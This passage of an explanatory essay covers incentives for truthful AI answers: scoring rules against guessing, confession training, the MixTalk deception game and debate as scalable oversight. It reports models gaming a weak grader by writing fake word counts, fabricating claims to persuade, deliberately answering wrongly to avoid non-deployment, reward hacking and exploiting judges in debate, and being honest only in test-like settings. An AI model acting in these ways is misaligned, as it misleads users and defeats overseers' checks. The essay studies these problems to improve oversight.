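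Readers seldom open the sources cited in AI search answers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside it in 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. The summaries did not necessarily cause that whole drop, since they may have appeared for different kinds of searches. Some readers may also have checked the answers another way, and many probably had no need to, because a small error about something like an actor's height hardly matters.

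Adding a link takes a provider almost no effort, so its presence alone is no better evidence than the bicycle seller's word. The link gives readers some reason to believe the claim if people are likely to follow it and the provider would lose something if it didn't support the claim.

Providers do not choose each false statement the way a liar does, but they do choose how much to spend on avoiding them. Suppose a company could cut its share of badly sourced answers from 30 to 15 percent at a cost of one cent per answer. A reader who catches a bad source uses the service less afterwards, which costs the company four dollars. If 1 percent of readers check, the improvement saves the company

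0.15 × 0.01 × $4 = $0.006

per answer, which is less than it costs. If 2 percent check, it saves 1.2 cents and is worth making.

All of a newspaper's readers see the same article, so if 10,000 people read it and 1 percent check a particular claim, about 100 people can complain to the editor if it is wrong. A chatbot may word its answer differently for each person, so perhaps only one person will ever see a given mistake. Studies like the broadcasters' partly make up for this by examining thousands of answers at once and publishing the results, which can harm a provider far more than one disappointed reader can.

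### Leaving the checking to others

The company's calculation changes if two readers in every hundred check the sources instead of one, but no individual reader's choice makes that difference. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models this kind of situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. The players use AI in their work and either verify its output where necessary or accept it to save time. The same structure fits readers of search answers.

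Suppose more reliable answers would be worth 30 cents a week to each reader, but providers will supply them only if most readers check. Suppose also that the time a reader spends checking is worth 20 cents more than what checking saves her directly.

| | Most others check | Few others check |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | 10 cents | −20 cents |
| She does not check | 30 cents | 0 |

She does better by not checking, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, they each get nothing instead of 10 cents.

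Not checking can also become a habit that nothing corrects. In Hila's account, how much people verify depends on their trust in the system, the errors they detect and the effort verifying takes. A reader who never opens a link detects few errors, so her trust stays high and she sees no reason to start. Hila argues that people may keep delegating even as quality falls, which the paper calls lock-in, because delegating takes little effort and everyone around them does it too.

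The paper is purely theoretical. It assumes the ranking of payoffs that creates the dilemma, but that ranking is wrong for any reader with enough at stake, such as someone looking up a drug dose, who should open the source for her own sake. Hila also expects that a persistent minority of careful users could prevent complete lock-in. In the invented example, 2 percent of readers were enough to change what the company did, and the other 98 percent benefited without doing anything.

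Institutions can change incentives through audits, penalties or rules about disclosing sources, and courts already do much of this. An opposing lawyer has a private reason to look for invented cases, because finding one damages his opponent as well as helping the judge and the public. In *Flycatcher*, the court also awarded fees to the lawyer who had reported the false citations. A reader who reports a bad link in a search answer usually gets nothing for it.

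### Checking a few claims at random

A reader who hasn't time to check every source can still learn a good deal by checking a few. If a share f of the claims are bad and she checks k of them at random, her chance of finding at least one bad claim is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^k.

The table gives exact figures for two of the court filings. In one, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, and in the other, 18 of 45 did not. The table also gives exact figures for a hypothetical search answer with one bad claim in ten.

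| Claims checked | *Flycatcher* brief | Al-Haroun's citations | Search answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 56% | 79% | 30% |
| 5 | 75% | 93% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | almost 100% | 100% |

Al-Haroun's solicitor would very probably have found an invented case by looking up five of the cases, which might have taken him ten minutes, and he would then have had good reason to look up the rest. A lawyer who found no problems in the first five would still need to check the others, since a single invented case can bring a sanction.

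The reader should choose which claims to check before she sees how convincing they are, for instance by always checking the third and the seventh. If she checks only those that look suspicious, she may miss the errors that sound most plausible. For each claim, she has to find the passage that supports it, because a working link proves only that the page exists. Asking the same chatbot whether its answer was right does not replace this check, as Schwartz found.

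She learns little about the search answer in the table from three clean checks, because she would get that result 70 percent of the time even if the answer contained the bad claim. If her decision depends on one claim, she should check that one, whether or not she checks the others.

Random checks are more useful for judging a service over time. If one claim in ten were bad, 30 random checks would find no bad claims only about 4 percent of the time, so a reader who follows one random link a day can find out in a month whether a service is usually better than that. The result applies only to the kinds of question she has been asking, and she will have to start again when the company replaces the model.

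## Penalties and verification applied to language models

A reader who catches a chatbot in a mistake can complain or stop using it, but the model loses nothing. It pays no fines, has no clients to lose, and usually carries no information from one user's conversation into another's. Applying the deterrence condition to a language model therefore requires first deciding what the penalty, F, could be.

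Penalties for false answers are easiest to find at the company that made the model, which can lose customers or a lawsuit over them. But developers and users also try to influence the model directly. During training, a developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A low score works somewhat like a penalty, although it comes before a user asks her question. A user can also write a threat or a promise into the prompt, the text the model responds to.

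### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models do not penalize wrong answers. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a guess with even a 5 percent chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers compete on these tests, which gives them a reason to train models that guess.

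This would matter less if models could nearly always answer correctly, but some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from his name. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only learned to imitate that text will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They asked one model for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

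They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

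| Chance of being right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

This is another form of the deterrence condition. The gain is the point earned for a right answer, and the chance of being wrong replaces the chance of being caught, since the grader catches every error.

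The penalty cannot give a model information it lacks. Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions and would guess right on 3 of the others. Under right-or-wrong grading, it guesses on the other 30 and gets 73 right and 27 wrong in total. Under the penalty, the best it can do is answer the 70 and respond "I don't know" to the other 30. That is a large improvement for a reader who cannot check the answers, but she does not learn anything new. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, adds that the incentive does not ensure that a model accurately estimates its chance of being right. A model that is 40 percent accurate but behaves as if it were 90 percent accurate will keep guessing.

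Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Other researchers have since tested how models behave under such rules.

### Models told about the penalty

The simplest test is to state the penalty in the prompt and see whether the model answers less often. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would earn one point for a right answer, get nothing for abstaining, and lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. When the penalty is 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, even on a test designed to be extremely hard.

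Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. When the researchers applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, all ten models in their main comparison scored better on the hardest test. The researchers conclude that models often detect their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

The models seem to have lacked both a good estimate of their own ignorance and the habit of acting on one. Even with the threshold applied for them, all ten scored below zero on that test when penalties were high, although they could have earned zero by never answering. Their stated confidence was often far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91 percent, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

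*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that the wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the size of the stakes. Moon tested four small open models, each at three stages of training, with a version of the rule that gives credit for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors, which should lead to the same choices. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The jump from 20 to 91 percent was therefore not evidence that the scoring rule was working.

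Moon then told the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The threshold still made almost no difference. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and co-authors, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities behind its answers, predicted when it would abstain. When its instructions gave no threshold, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence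 of about 77 percent. GPT-4o therefore seems to have something like its own threshold, which a stated threshold does not simply replace. Moon cites a test in which it abstained on 47 percent of questions when the stated threshold was only 10 percent.

### Penalties during training

A stated penalty may fail because the model has not been trained to respond to one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models prompts with penalties of up to 100 points, and also trained models on penalties. According to Moon's summary of the training results, models that each learned a single high penalty were better at choosing when to answer than a threshold applied from outside, but one model that had to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated responded only weakly.

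Moon got a similar result with a small model trained on examples that stated different thresholds. After training on four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its responses often did not follow the rule it had been taught. Moon also cites a study in which training a model with the option to abstain could lead it to abstain every time. Large penalties create this risk because abstaining always scores zero, so a model that starts out getting most answers wrong may learn to abstain before it learns which questions it can answer correctly.

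*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that does not require the developer to choose a threshold. The model gives an answer and says how confident it is, and the developer scores both. The Brier score for the confidence penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60 percent of the time loses 0.24 points on average by stating 60 percent, 0.33 by stating 90 percent, and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

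Cooter and Emons's truth bonds worked similarly, charging a witness more for sounding surer than she was. The paper reports that the method made models more accurate and brought their stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy. A reader who can rely on the stated confidence can set her own threshold for accepting an answer, such as a higher one for a drug dose than for an actor's height.

### Rewarding confessions

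All of these methods need a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, training rewards wrong answers that the grader marks as right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model trained to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was a weaker model that counted badly, and the model in training learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words.

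OpenAI responded by training the model to report on itself. After the main answer, the model is prompted to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and admissions in it don't affect the main answer's score. For the letter, the confession acknowledged that the model had got the word counts wrong.

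Training can favour fooling the grader that scores a model's answers while also favouring honesty with the grader that scores its confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a programming example. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the first grader with a program that only appears to work. Training then favours the trick. If the model denies the trick in its confession, it may again have a 50 percent chance of being believed. An honest admission might succeed 90 percent of the time, because the model can easily show the second grader what it did. Training therefore favours the admission.

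The experiment with the poor counter fits this explanation. As training went on, the grader became worse at detecting when the main answer broke the rules. The same weak grader also graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate until the model being trained admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess averaged 4.4 percent. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, not just those that broke the instructions. The share of violations that the model failed to confess would then depend on how often it broke its instructions, from about 9 percent if it did so half of the time to 44 percent if it did so a tenth of the time.

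Courts often go easier on lawyers who admit to citing invented cases. OpenAI is more lenient when it trains models to confess, because a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever it gained by cheating and also earns a reward for the admission. An honest report that nothing went wrong earns that reward too, so confessions do not make cheating more attractive, but they do not deter it either. OpenAI presents them as a way to discover misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

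Confessions are also least useful for the errors that readers of AI answers probably meet most often. Barak and colleagues found that the model was less likely to confess when it was confused than when it had misbehaved intentionally. A model cannot confess to inventing a case if it cannot detect that the case is invented. It may also answer only the questions it is asked, so developers can miss misbehaviour they did not think to ask about.

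In one set of tests, the instructions said that a model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed, and some models deliberately gave wrong answers. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not the reason for them. OpenAI ran these small experiments on its own model and does not report that anyone outside the company checked them.

### Threats and tips

Some users add threats or offers of money to their prompts, hoping for better answers. In a 2025 report, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions. Threats and tips generally made no significant difference to overall accuracy, though they could unpredictably raise or lower accuracy on individual questions.

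In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), one model rated its own motivation at 81 with no incentive and at 89 when the prompt threatened a loss of money. Its performance score was 5.11 without the threat and 5.06 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. An offer of money lowered the score slightly more. The model's rating of its own motivation was therefore not a useful guide to how it would perform.

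Telling a model what kind of answer to give works better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts with and without a passage stressing the importance of a competition and the need to perform well. Judges preferred the writing produced with the passage 77 percent of the time. Both prompts offered the same prize, a donation to a children's hospital, so the passage must have made the difference. But the test covered essays, translations and similar writing, which can get better without becoming more truthful.

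*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared prompts that praised caution with prompts that praised confidence. The model expressed uncertainty in 13 to 17 percent of its answers when the prompt praised caution, and in 4 percent when it praised confidence. In one setting, the model also solved 19 of 24 maths problems with the caution prompt and 16 with the confidence prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other setting, it solved the same number with both.

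These results resemble Moon's. A prompt changes the model's behaviour much more when it describes the desired answer than when it threatens a penalty for a wrong one. The user also has no way to carry out such a threat. Writing "say so if you are not sure" would work better than offering a thousand dollars.

### When a model can be caught lying

Models respond more clearly to the risk of being caught when they know the truth and have been told to persuade someone. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk, in which one language model, the sender, describes something to another, the receiver. Depending on the version, the sender is selling a used car, applying for a job or filing an insurance claim.

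The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, such as the condition of the tyres, each on a scale from 0 to 4. It can make true or false claims about as many of them as it likes, but each claim slightly reduces its reward. Only half of the facts are checkable, and the receiver has a limited number of checks, between two and four when there are 12 facts. The receiver then estimates every fact. The sender gains from accurate estimates of some facts and from high estimates of others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender earns nothing for persuasion in that round.

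That is a heavy penalty. Suppose an honest message would earn the sender 0.50 and one lie about a checkable fact would raise this to 0.55. The lie pays only if

(1 − p) × 0.55 > 0.50,

so the chance of being caught must be below about 9 percent. A receiver that picks three of the six checkable facts at random will check any one of them half of the time.

Some of the models lied about checkable facts anyway. The table gives average scores in the games with 12 facts. The fabrication score measures how far the sender's claims about checkable facts were from the truth, giving more weight to important facts.

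| Model | Fabrication as sender | Score as sender | Score as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Fabrication seems to have helped the senders little, since GPT-5-mini did as well as Grok while fabricating a fifth as much. Some lies may still have been reasonable risks, because some checks were unreliable and a sender could guess which facts the receiver would ignore. With 24 facts and more checks, receivers caught Kimi's fabrications more often, and Grok overtook Kimi as the best sender.

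GPT-4.1-mini judged the facts about as accurately as the other receivers but spent so much on checks that its score was negative. Checking can therefore cost a receiver more than the errors it prevents. Mahmud and colleagues improved Grok's results by telling it how often the most successful receivers had checked each claim. In the larger games, Grok's spending on checks fell by 19 percent and its judgment did not get worse.

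To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers had Grok play the sender and GPT-5-mini the receiver under different rules. Without checks, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared, but Grok left out the unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate with these automatic checks and least accurate without checks, so omission did not cancel the benefit of checking. Fact-checks had a similar effect on the Italian politicians, who also said less.

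This comparison used only one pair of models, and the penalties were points in a game. The version without checks also deducted no points for making claims, which may be part of why Grok mentioned more facts there. The researchers never varied the penalty separately from the checks, so the results do not show how much the penalty contributed.

The MixTalk results show a model changing what it says when the rules of a game change, which most tests of stated penalties did not find. A likely reason is that the sender in MixTalk has the true facts and only has to decide whether to lie about them, while a model answering a quiz question has to work out whether its own answer is true.

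In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) varied the penalty, which few tests have done. GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed financial trades to a risk manager and could back each proposal with specific claims, such as that the risk was within a limit. The risk manager audited 30 percent of the proposals. The table shows the trader's expected gain from a false claim, assuming that an audit would always catch it.

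| Gain if approved | Penalty if caught | Expected gain from a false claim | Audits that found a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 17% |

Under the deterrence condition, the trader should have misreported in the first two cases and been honest in the third, but the number of failed audits barely changed. Bańka and Chudziak see this as a sign that the system resists the incentive to misreport, but the trader may have ignored the payoffs. Fewer than 1 percent of approved trades broke the rules even without audits, so the threat of an audit can hardly explain the low rate.

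### Does a model have anything to lose?

In Lupia and McCubbins's account, a listener believes a speaker if she thinks that he knows the answer and that he either shares her interests or has enough to lose by lying. A language model, like a person, can lack knowledge. It is harder to judge whether a model shares the listener's interests, because it may not have any.

One could argue that their conditions therefore do not apply. Penalties deter people because people look ahead, and the bicycle seller is honest because he wants to avoid a fine. Once training is over, no score depends on what the model tells this particular reader, and she cannot make it worse off. On this view, she should treat the model as an instrument, like a thermometer, and find out how often it is right. Questions about incentives would only distract her.

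But the deterrence condition does not require the speaker to feel a loss. It is useful as long as speakers lie less when the penalty for lying is larger, and training can teach a model to do this if the grader can detect the falsehoods. Past penalties then discourage the model from lying roughly as the prospect of a fine discourages the seller. Hume's explanation of human honesty also relied partly on a settled inclination to tell the truth. A reader who believes a model because of such an inclination is relying on its habits, as Kant's neighbours relied on his.

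The first argument seems right about threats in prompts, and the second seems right about training. A reader who accepts both should care a good deal about what the developer rewarded. Most developers do not describe this in enough detail for her to judge, so she is like a buyer who has heard that the website inspects bicycles but not how often.

A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may also learn to be honest only in situations that resemble tests. If the auditors in Gujarat had known which readings the colleges would re-check, they could have reported only those honestly. Developers can reduce this risk by making tests hard to recognise and by grading ordinary tasks as well. Barak and colleagues say an advantage of confessions is that the grader does not need to know the right answer, so developers can use them throughout training and not only in special tests.

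Verification in Lupia and McCubbins's sense corrects a false answer whether the cause is a lie, a guess or confusion, so the reader doesn't need to know the model's motives. It is hard to find someone to check the answer, particularly when it is too long or technical for the reader. One proposal is to have a second model argue against the first.

A language model with no interests of its own can still serve someone else's. The models acting as senders in MixTalk had no cars to sell, but they misdescribed cars because a prompt told them to maximise a score. A car dealer could give similar instructions to the chatbot on its website, and a buyer would not see them. The buyer should be as cautious of the chatbot as of the dealer, and look for a penalty that the dealer would face if the chatbot lied.

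## Two AI models arguing before a judge

A buyer who distrusts a dealer's chatbot could ask a second chatbot to argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems similarly. Two models receive the same question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so training favours whatever wins debates.

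The proposal is meant for questions the judge could not answer alone, such as whether a proof thousands of pages long contains a mistake. It is mainly a training method. After training, a user can ask one of the models a question without holding a debate.

Everything depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard it as something to test. It can also be put in terms of the deterrence condition, with losing the debate as the penalty. Let h be the chance that an honest answer wins, and p the chance that the opponent refutes a lie and the judge accepts the refutation. A lie wins with probability 1 − p, so honesty pays better when

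p > 1 − h.

If an honest answer wins half of the time, the opponent has to refute more than half of all lies.

### Checking only the disputed point

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is a debate about how many prime numbers a range contains. For example, there are 172 below 1,024. The judge doesn't have time to count them but can add and can check whether a single number is prime.

Suppose one model, the claimant, answers that there are 173 primes below 1,024. The rules require it to split that count at 512, and it gives 97 for the lower half and 76 for the upper. The upper half contains only 75 primes, so the other model, the challenger, disputes that figure. The claimant must then split the 76 between two smaller ranges, and at least one of the new figures must also be wrong. After ten halvings, the dispute is about a single number, perhaps 713, which the claimant must count as prime.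 The judge divides 713 by 23, gets 31, and rules for the challenger.

The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. A range of about a million would require 20 additions. A claimant that gave the true answer, 172, would have been safe because the challenger could not have found a false half to attack.

The method works because each answer commits the claimant to something the challenger can attack next. Bentham wanted a written record of testimony for much the same reason. Irving and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, using as judge a program that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4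 percent if the liar could change its answer.

Mathematical guarantees for debate usually assume that the judge makes the final check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a human judge may get it wrong. If the judge in the example makes a mistake in the division, the claimant wins despite lying.

### Early tests against a single adviser

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question came with a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the researchers told each debater which to defend. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text.

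For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, a model that argued for one answer and responded to questions. The researchers gave the adviser the wrong answer to defend half the time.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges answered more accurately after hearing models trained to win debates, but not after hearing a lone adviser trained to persuade.

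The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked only the story, so the debaters may have helped mainly by finding the right passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine sets of questions. Some involved a text hidden from the judge, and others covered subjects such as maths and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters did. The judges were language models, mostly weaker than the debaters. They did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task. When a text was hidden, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone. When no text was hidden, the gains over judging alone were small or absent. Of the two judges that Kenton and colleagues consider most informative, one did significantly better with debate than alone (p = 0.037) and the other did not (p =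 0.1).

An adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is also easy to outperform. When Kenton and colleagues counted only cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen, debate lost most of its advantage. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the adviser chose correctly 84 percent of the time. The strongest judge was about as accurate with the adviser as with debate, and weaker judges did better with the adviser. The adviser also did better on the hidden-text questions.

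Debate still exposed many more of the wrong answers. That matters for training, because rewarding an adviser for convincing the judge of a wrong answer makes the error more likely.

### Newer tests

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with an adviser that always defended its own answer. In the paper's version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

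| Debating model | Judge | Task | Gain over a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence instead of a claim to verify. Five pairs are too few to establish this conclusion, but it is plausible. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from hearing one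 independent objection.

People have also judged debates without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

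This supports debate only modestly. The judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. The advantage over a single adviser is less certain than the improvement on the judges' own first answers, because the two groups ended only nine points apart and the five experiments with people included 507 judgments in total. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

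### A flaw that neither side can find

The challenger in the prime-counting example wins because it knows which half of the count is wrong. But in 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described debates in which the honest side knows that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls such arguments obfuscated and gives the example of testing whether a number is prime.

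A quick calculation can show that a huge number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest claimant says that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these 1,024 statements is false, but finding out which could take impractically long, even for a computer. If only one is false and the challenger picks at random, it will pick the false one about once in a thousand debates, so the dishonest claimant wins almost every time. A judge who understood the quick calculation could settle the matter, but most subjects have no equivalent test.

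Newer protocols try to change what the honest side has to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest model can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest model that uses vastly more. The 2025 protocol addresses obfuscated arguments more directly. The challenger doesn't have to find the false step and instead estimates how likely each step is to be true. It could give each of the 1,024 statements a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Those estimates allow for one of the statements being false, so they don't support the conclusion. If the claimant can't find the false step either, it will struggle to show that any of the estimates is far off.

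These mathematical results about idealised debaters give some reason to think the problem has a solution, but much less reason to expect models arguing in ordinary language before a tired human judge to find it.

### Judges who prefer the better arguer

A judge may also reward persuasive skill instead of truth. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University compared how well AI systems and people could change others' views on political issues in text conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

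The listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Persuasion depended more on how many claims a persuader made than on how many were accurate.

This result gives reason to doubt that a judge will simply recognise the truth, but the study is better evidence about single advisers than about debate. Listeners heard only one persuader in each conversation, with no opponent to point out false claims. The questions were also about policy preferences, which mostly have no right answer.

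The study also suggests a partial remedy, which is to limit both sides to the same length. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Khan and colleagues had already found that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, so they limited debaters to 150 words per turn. Equal limits prevent either side from winning just by writing more, but they don't help the judge spot a false claim.

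Verified quotations help judges reach the right answer. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were less accurate when they saw only the debaters' arguments than when they also saw the quotations, and most accurate when they saw only the quotations. The researchers acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. But a genuine quotation can mislead out of context, and some of a model's knowledge comes from no source it could quote.

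Skill may become a bigger problem once developers train models to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models to debate in front of a weaker model judge improved accuracy in maths but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) than ordinary training by a model grader. An opponent therefore seems to make the judge harder, but not impossible, to fool.

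### Two copies of the same model

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. But both copies share any falsehood the model has learned. When they can choose their answers, they may agree on the falsehood, so that the judge hears no objection to it.

Suppose a model gets one question in ten wrong. An equally accurate opponent whose mistakes were unrelated would miss about a tenth of these errors, leaving about 1 percent of all answers wrong and unchallenged. If the opponent were a copy that made all the same mistakes, 10 percent of answers would be wrong and unchallenged. Goldman makes this point about experts, arguing that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would repeat the first one's mistakes.

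Using a different model may help less than expected. *SLMJury* (2026) studied judges instead of debaters and found that the best panel of three models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. But Elasky and colleagues used one model as both author and critic in each pair and found large gains in three of five pairs. A model can apparently catch some of its own errors when asked to check an answer, perhaps because checking is often easier than solving.

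### What debate borrows from a trial

Debate reproduces the adversarial parts of a trial. Two sides with opposed interests can question each other's claims, and a judge with no stake in the answer decides. Irving and colleagues compare debate to legal argument, but their debaters may choose which answer to defend, so nobody has to defend a lie. Khan and Carro and their colleagues assigned the sides, which makes their experiments more like trials than the original proposal was.

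A trial also has rules that do not depend on the other side's skill. A witness who lies under oath may be punished whatever the verdict, but a model that makes false statements and wins a debate receives the same reward as one that wins honestly. Most debates also have nothing like the hearsay rule to keep untested claims from the judge. Verified quotations come closest, but the debater can still say whatever it likes around them.

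A developer could add a penalty from outside the debate. Suppose lying raises a model's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, and the developer later checks one debate in twenty against a known answer. If the model keeps any win even when its lie is found, the penalty must outweigh two wins to deter lying. The developer would need some questions with known answers that the model cannot recognise as checks.

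Debate may also have had little influence so far on the answers people read. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. So the buyer on the dealer's website has no reason to assume that the chatbot there ever had to defend its answers against an opponent.

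## Holding AI companies to what they and their systems say

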